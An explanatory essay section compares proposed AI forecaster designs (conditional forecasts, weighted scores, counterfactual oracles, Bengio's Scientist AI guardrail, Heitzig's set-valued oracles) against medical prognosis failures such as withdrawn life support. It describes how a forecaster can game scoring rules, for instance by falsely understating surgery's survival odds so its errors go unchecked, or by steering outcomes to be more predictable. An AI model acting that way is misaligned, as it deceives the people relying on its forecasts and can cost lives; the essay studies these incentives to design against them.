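The most promising difference is that a user can ask an AI for a separate forecast for each choice. The ICH Score gives one number, but a foundation can ask an AI for the chance of success with funding and the chance without it. FutureSearch added a feature for this kind of forecast after Alexander sent the company a draft of his essay. In the funding example, an AI that correctly answered "60% with funding, 2% without" would give the foundation the information it needed.

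How much this helps depends on conditional forecasting, a skill that AI forecasters haven't yet shown. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying it with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it again, so they can see both outcomes and score both forecasts. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected AI systems to improve gradually at conditional forecasting, but thought the best humans were still better at it.

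## AI predictor designs judged against the clinical record

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI forecaster that would have no incentive to bring about what they predict. The hospital cases are a hard test for these designs because the forecasters there seldom had a bad motive. An EEG has no motives, and a doctor who calculates an ICH Score gets no reward if the patient dies as predicted. So we can ask which of the clinical failures each design would have prevented.

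### A separate forecast for each action

Sometimes no forecast can come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. Cases always stay low with distancing and are always high without it, so a forecast of 90% leads to few cases and a forecast of 10% leads to many. The old guarantee that a self-consistent forecast exists fails here because the outcome jumps as the forecast crosses 50%.

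The forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Officials then choose distancing, but both forecasts would be correct whatever they chose. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if announcing it can affect the outcome only through the action it names. If the announcement could also affect the outcome in some other way, they can construct cases with no correct forecast.

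Conditional forecasts would have helped parents facing a birth at 22 weeks, who needed the survival rate for treated babies rather than the much lower rate for all babies. With such forecasts, the cancer centre would also have seen that radiotherapy doubled survival for patients with fast-growing tumours.

In hospitals, a forecast can also affect the outcome through treatments it doesn't specify. Suppose a family asks for the chance of survival if the ventilator stays on. A doctor who expects death may keep the ventilator running but hold back dialysis or surgery, so a pessimistic forecast can still lower that chance. To prevent this, the forecast would have to specify all of the patient's care, which is much harder to define and record than ventilator use alone. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be difficult to justify in practice.

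### The option nobody chose

Conditional forecasts also let a forecaster make a false statement that nobody can check. In a medical version of an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from earlier work, a patient has a 50% chance of survival with surgery and 25% with drugs, and the doctors choose the treatment with the higher forecast. A forecaster who gives both figures correctly has an expected squared error of 0.25, because the doctors operate and a 50% chance gives the largest expected error an accurate forecast can have.

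If she instead claims that surgery offers only a 20% chance of survival, the doctors use drugs. Her 25% forecast for drugs is correct, and her expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody has surgery, so no outcome contradicts the false 20%. Over 100 such patients, 25 more die than would have with surgery, yet every checkable forecast is perfectly calibrated. The coma test with no recorded errors had the same flaw, though nobody meant to deceive.

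It might seem enough for the doctors to make occasional exceptions. Suppose they choose at random, in 10% of cases, to give the treatment with the lower forecast. The table shows the forecaster's expected error, so lower numbers are better for her:

| | Correct forecast for surgery (50%) | False forecast for surgery (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors always follow the forecast | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 10% random exceptions, ordinary score | 0.244 | 0.203 |
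| 10% random exceptions, weighted score | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Under the ordinary score, the false forecast still does better, and it would until exceptions made up about 29% of cases. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary accuracy scores can reward false forecasts even if every action has some chance of being chosen. Their proof uses a contrived decision-maker who becomes much more likely to take the easier-to-predict action after one particular false forecast. Few doctors behave like that, but the example above needs only doctors who follow the better forecast.

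The last row uses a method that Boeken and colleagues attribute to a 2011 paper by Chen and others. It divides each error by the chance that the decision-maker would choose the action they took. If a treatment had a 10% chance of being chosen, the error is multiplied by ten, which makes up for how rarely its result is seen. The correct forecast then has the lower expected error. The method works only if every action has some chance of being taken, because outcomes that never occur can't be scored. The scorer also has to know those chances.

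A foundation could meet both conditions by funding a random one in 20 of the programmes it would otherwise reject. These would be typical of the rejected programmes, unlike those that survive because their supporters know something encouraging. Similarly, if the cancer centre had kept giving radiotherapy to a random tenth of patients with fast tumours, the data for a retrained conditional model would still have shown about 50% survival with treatment.

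Doctors can't randomly choose whose ventilator to switch off. An impact trial can show whether using the forecast harms patients, but not how each patient would have done with the other treatment. Researchers can instead use records to estimate each patient's chance of having life support withdrawn and weight patients accordingly, as Healy and colleagues did with simulated head injuries. But records may omit some of the reasons for withdrawal, and the weights can become very large. If only 2% of patients with certain signs stay on life support, each of them counts as 50 patients, and one surprising recovery can change the result.

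### Rewarding the forecaster differently

Boeken and colleagues offer two other ways to score forecasts. One rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out. If she earned a point for every survivor, she would average 0.50 points per patient with the correct forecasts above and 0.25 with the false ones. Adding a bonus for accuracy keeps her honest about the chances of survival under the treatment the doctors use, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending.

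This would have discouraged forecasts that led doctors to withhold useful radiotherapy. But someone has to decide what counts as a good result, and a reward for survival would encourage forecasts that led doctors to treat patients who would rather die than live with a severe disability. The forecaster could also be wrong about the unused treatment without losing any reward, as long as she ranked it below the better one. A family with different values might then choose badly because of her figures.

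The other approach removes the advantage of making outcomes easier to predict. Expected squared error has two parts:

expected error = (true chance − forecast)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

The first part of the error is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is how unpredictable the outcome is. In the biased coin example, announcing 83% instead of 75% lowered the total error from 0.188 to 0.183 but raised the first part from 0 to about 0.004. A forecaster scored only on the first part does best by announcing 75%.

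Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the first part from repeated outcomes, and tested their estimates on artificial data. The method requires at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it can't score a single forecast about the fall of a government. It also would not have protected the cancer patients, because the retrained model's forecasts matched survival exactly and would have received the best possible score despite the extra deaths.

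#### Two outcomes and three

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether the choice of score alone, without any estimation, could encourage honest forecasts when those forecasts influence the outcome. Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, reward honesty when the forecast has no influence. They found that when it does have influence, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once she has announced it. For yes-or-no questions, though, they showed that some scores bring the best forecast as close as we like to a self-consistent one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited.

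The biased coin shows how this can work. Suppose a forecaster who announces probability p receives

e^(kp) × (1 + k(1 − p)) if the event happens, and e^(kp) × (1 − kp) if it does not,

where the designer chooses k. Her best forecast is then 75 + 25/k per cent. With k at 10 this is 77.5%, and with k at 100 it is 75.25%, compared with 83% under squared error. The price is a very uneven reward. Even with k at 10, she has about 3,000 times as much at stake when she announces 90% as when she announces 10%.

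Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can do this for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. That limits the approach in medicine, since a family deciding about life support usually needs separate probabilities for death, severe disability and good recovery.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion about yes-or-no forecasts. He showed that standard scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, then added audits to his model and found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive. Chan's evidence consists of proofs and numerical examples, and Oesterheld and colleagues' results are also mathematical, so neither shows how people or AI systems would respond to such scores in practice.

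### Scoring only the answers that nobody read

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits a 2018 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke with the idea of making an AI safe by letting it only answer questions. In one version, often called a counterfactual oracle, a random device locks away some of the answers before anyone reads them, and the developers reward the AI only for those unread answers. Since an unread answer can't influence anyone, the AI can't improve its score by changing the outcome.

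In the funding example, suppose that the foundation continues a programme whenever it receives no forecast. An unread forecast of 60% then has about half the expected error of an unread forecast of 10%. This reverses the result for forecasts that the foundation reads, so training would now favour the correct forecast of 60%. However, the foundation gets no advice on programmes whose forecasts it leaves unread, and it may have to wait years to score those forecasts.

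Researchers do much the same when they freeze blood samples until a coma study is over. Freezing the samples would have helped in the 2012 enolase study, where the treating doctors could see the results.

Keeping forecasts unread would not have exposed the errors that tests A and B inherited from an older test, because doctors were already using the older test to decide when to withdraw life support. An AI scored on unread forecasts in that hospital would learn to predict death for everyone whose treatment the doctors were about to stop, including patients who could have recovered. Similarly, if the foundation usually cuts programmes unless someone recommends them, the best unread forecast would be 2%. An answer also isn't really unread if another copy of the AI has already given it to nine other foundations.

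Heitzig objects that these answers describe what would happen if no one read them, but anyone who uses an answer has read it, and the outcome may depend on what she now believes. This is a serious problem for a trader who wants to know tomorrow's price. It matters less to a family deciding about life support, because they want to know the patient's chances if treatment continues. A forecast that assumes continued treatment and no reader could give them an estimate, if doctors sometimes continued treatment for such patients.

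### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues try to remove the incentive from training. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, first labels everything in the training data as either an observed fact or a claim someone made. If a doctor writes "no chance of recovery" in a patient's notes, the AI learns that the doctor wrote it and must separately assign a probability that it was true.

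Training then moves the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for this fixed data set and the starting assumptions. The predictor also learns to treat its own announcements as actions. It can estimate what would happen if it announced 10%, but nothing that happens after an announcement changes its training in the same run. Separate software, whose rules people can inspect, decides which answers to release.

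Distinguishing facts from claims could be valuable in a hospital. Standard language models learn to imitate what people write, which in these records would include a good deal of pessimism. A predictor that worked as intended would also take into account that every earlier patient with a certain sign had died after treatment was withdrawn, so it should be uncertain how the next one would do with treatment.

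Bengio and colleagues answer several objections:

- **A predictor trained to be accurate might learn to make the world more predictable.** They reply that training never rewards it for doing so, because the data are fixed. But they would allow outcomes from after its release into the data for a later predictor, which could then repeat the mistake of the retrained cancer model.
- **Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident.** Their main theorem multiplies two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and the most that training could increase this share. If those were one in a million and 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, but they can't yet calculate either.
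- **A predictor might believe one thing and report another.** They would make it state the reasoning behind its answers in ordinary language and check that the probabilities fit together. They concede that this solves only part of the problem.

Their argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to harm that requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly passes 100 replies to each of 100 people as safe. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

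Many hospital prognoses erred in the same direction without anyone coordinating them, because doctors had seen similar patients die after withdrawal of treatment and had read the same studies. A predictor that learned from their records could make the same errors and still match its training target perfectly. The theorem does not cover this because it compares the predictor with that target, whether or not the target is right. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data, and they report no experiments.

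#### Withholding a dangerous forecast

The design also includes a guardrail, which compares the predicted risk of some specified harm if the software releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. If the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by too much, the software withholds it. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

Suppose a hospital used this guardrail with death as the harm, although it is meant for much larger harms. A patient has a 50% chance of dying if the doctors receive no forecast, and a 95% chance if they receive a gloomy one and withdraw treatment. The log-odds rise from 0 to 2.9, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would withhold the forecast. It would allow an alarm that lowered a patient's risk from 50% to 10%.

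This guardrail comes closer than any other part of the design to preventing the harm seen in hospitals, but it works only if the predictor correctly predicts that the patient could survive with treatment. If it has learned from old records that such patients die whatever the doctors do, it will calculate no added risk and release the forecast. The guardrail may also withhold forecasts that families need. A rise in risk from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, so the software would withhold an accurate forecast from the family of a patient who was almost certain to die anyway.

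### When several forecasts would come true

Suppose a comatose patient has a 50% chance of survival with treatment and none without it, and his doctors withdraw treatment whenever the forecast chance of survival is below 30%. Forecasts of 50% and 0% are both self-consistent, because the doctors continue treatment after the first and withdraw it after the second. Both are also perfectly calibrated, but the 0% forecast, which leads to his death, has the better expected squared error (0 compared with 0.25).

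The exponential reward described above has a different bias, because it always favours the highest self-consistent probability. The forecaster would announce a 50% chance of survival if asked about survival and a 100% chance of death if asked about death, so the wording of the question could determine whether the patient lived.

Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the software that releases the answers. It looks for numbers that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of announcing them. If it finds several, it follows a written rule that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If it finds none, it can choose the number that comes closest. For the comatose patient, a rule that counted death as harm would select 50%. Someone still has to make a value judgement, but the rule makes it visible, which is an improvement on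 choosing by squared error.

Heitzig instead wants to remove the AI's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. In his example, a founder asks an AI "oracle" how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer before deciding how much money to provide. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would prove accurate once given. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly higher one would lead towards 90% and a slightly lower one towards 10%. Heitzig argues that an oracle that picks one of these numbers is making a decision about her company on grounds she did not give in her question.

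Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. It starts with the chance of success if it gave no answer, here 40%. It then calculates the chance if it announced 40%, which is about 31%, and adds that to the set. It keeps adding the results of announcing any selection of the numbers collected so far, until nothing new appears. This can take infinitely many steps, but Heitzig shows how rounding can make the process finite. The founder's real chance will be in the final set no matter how she narrows that set down before acting on it.

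Heitzig uses a theorem about ordered sets to prove that a smallest set of this kind always exists. If announcing the answer has no effect, the set contains only the ordinary forecast. For the founder, the set runs from 10% to about 26%, with some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the process started from 40% and moved towards the pessimistic end. A variant that must include every self-consistent forecast ranges from 10% to 90%. Heitzig does not settle which is better, so the designer still has to choose between a pessimistic answer and a very wide one.

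His rule would also have preserved the habits of the hospitals described earlier. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of survival with treatment. If the doctors would continue treatment without a forecast, the oracle reports 50%. If they would withdraw it out of habit, the oracle starts at 0% and stays there. The variant would tell the family that the patient's chance is somewhere between 0% and 50%, although it could be given as 50% if treatment continues and 0% if it stops.

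Sets could be more useful for expressing doubt. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use a range of estimated risks and refer a case to a person when the range is too wide for a clear decision. European doctors already have a category for such cases, the indeterminate prognosis. He also acknowledges that the oracle would have to estimate the effects of answers it never gives, and those estimates can never be checked against outcomes. His evidence consists of proofs and the worked startup example. The paper is a preprint, and Heitzig states that he produced the text with help from an AI assistant, Claude Opus 5, and takes full responsibility for it.

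### An honest forecast can still do harm

Lagebrant and colleagues' comparison with Korean patients suggests that some people would have recovered well if their doctors had not withdrawn life support. Removing a motive from the coma tests could not have prevented this harm, because the tests had no goals and nobody rewarded them for influencing doctors.

Even a perfect predictor's forecasts could have contributed to the same decisions. For the 100 patients who each had a 90% chance of dying with full treatment, an honest conditional forecast would put the risk of death at 90% with treatment and 100% without. The doctors could still withdraw life support from all of them. Whether that was right would depend on what each patient wanted, and none of these designs can ensure that anyone asks about the patients' wishes.

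Withholding a forecast is not always cautious either. Bengio and colleagues treat it as the cautious option because they assume people will then do nothing, and they say that situations where this assumption is false need separate analysis. Intensive care is one of them. In Mannheim, doctors withdrew treatment from more than a third of the patients whose tests had left their prognosis indeterminate.
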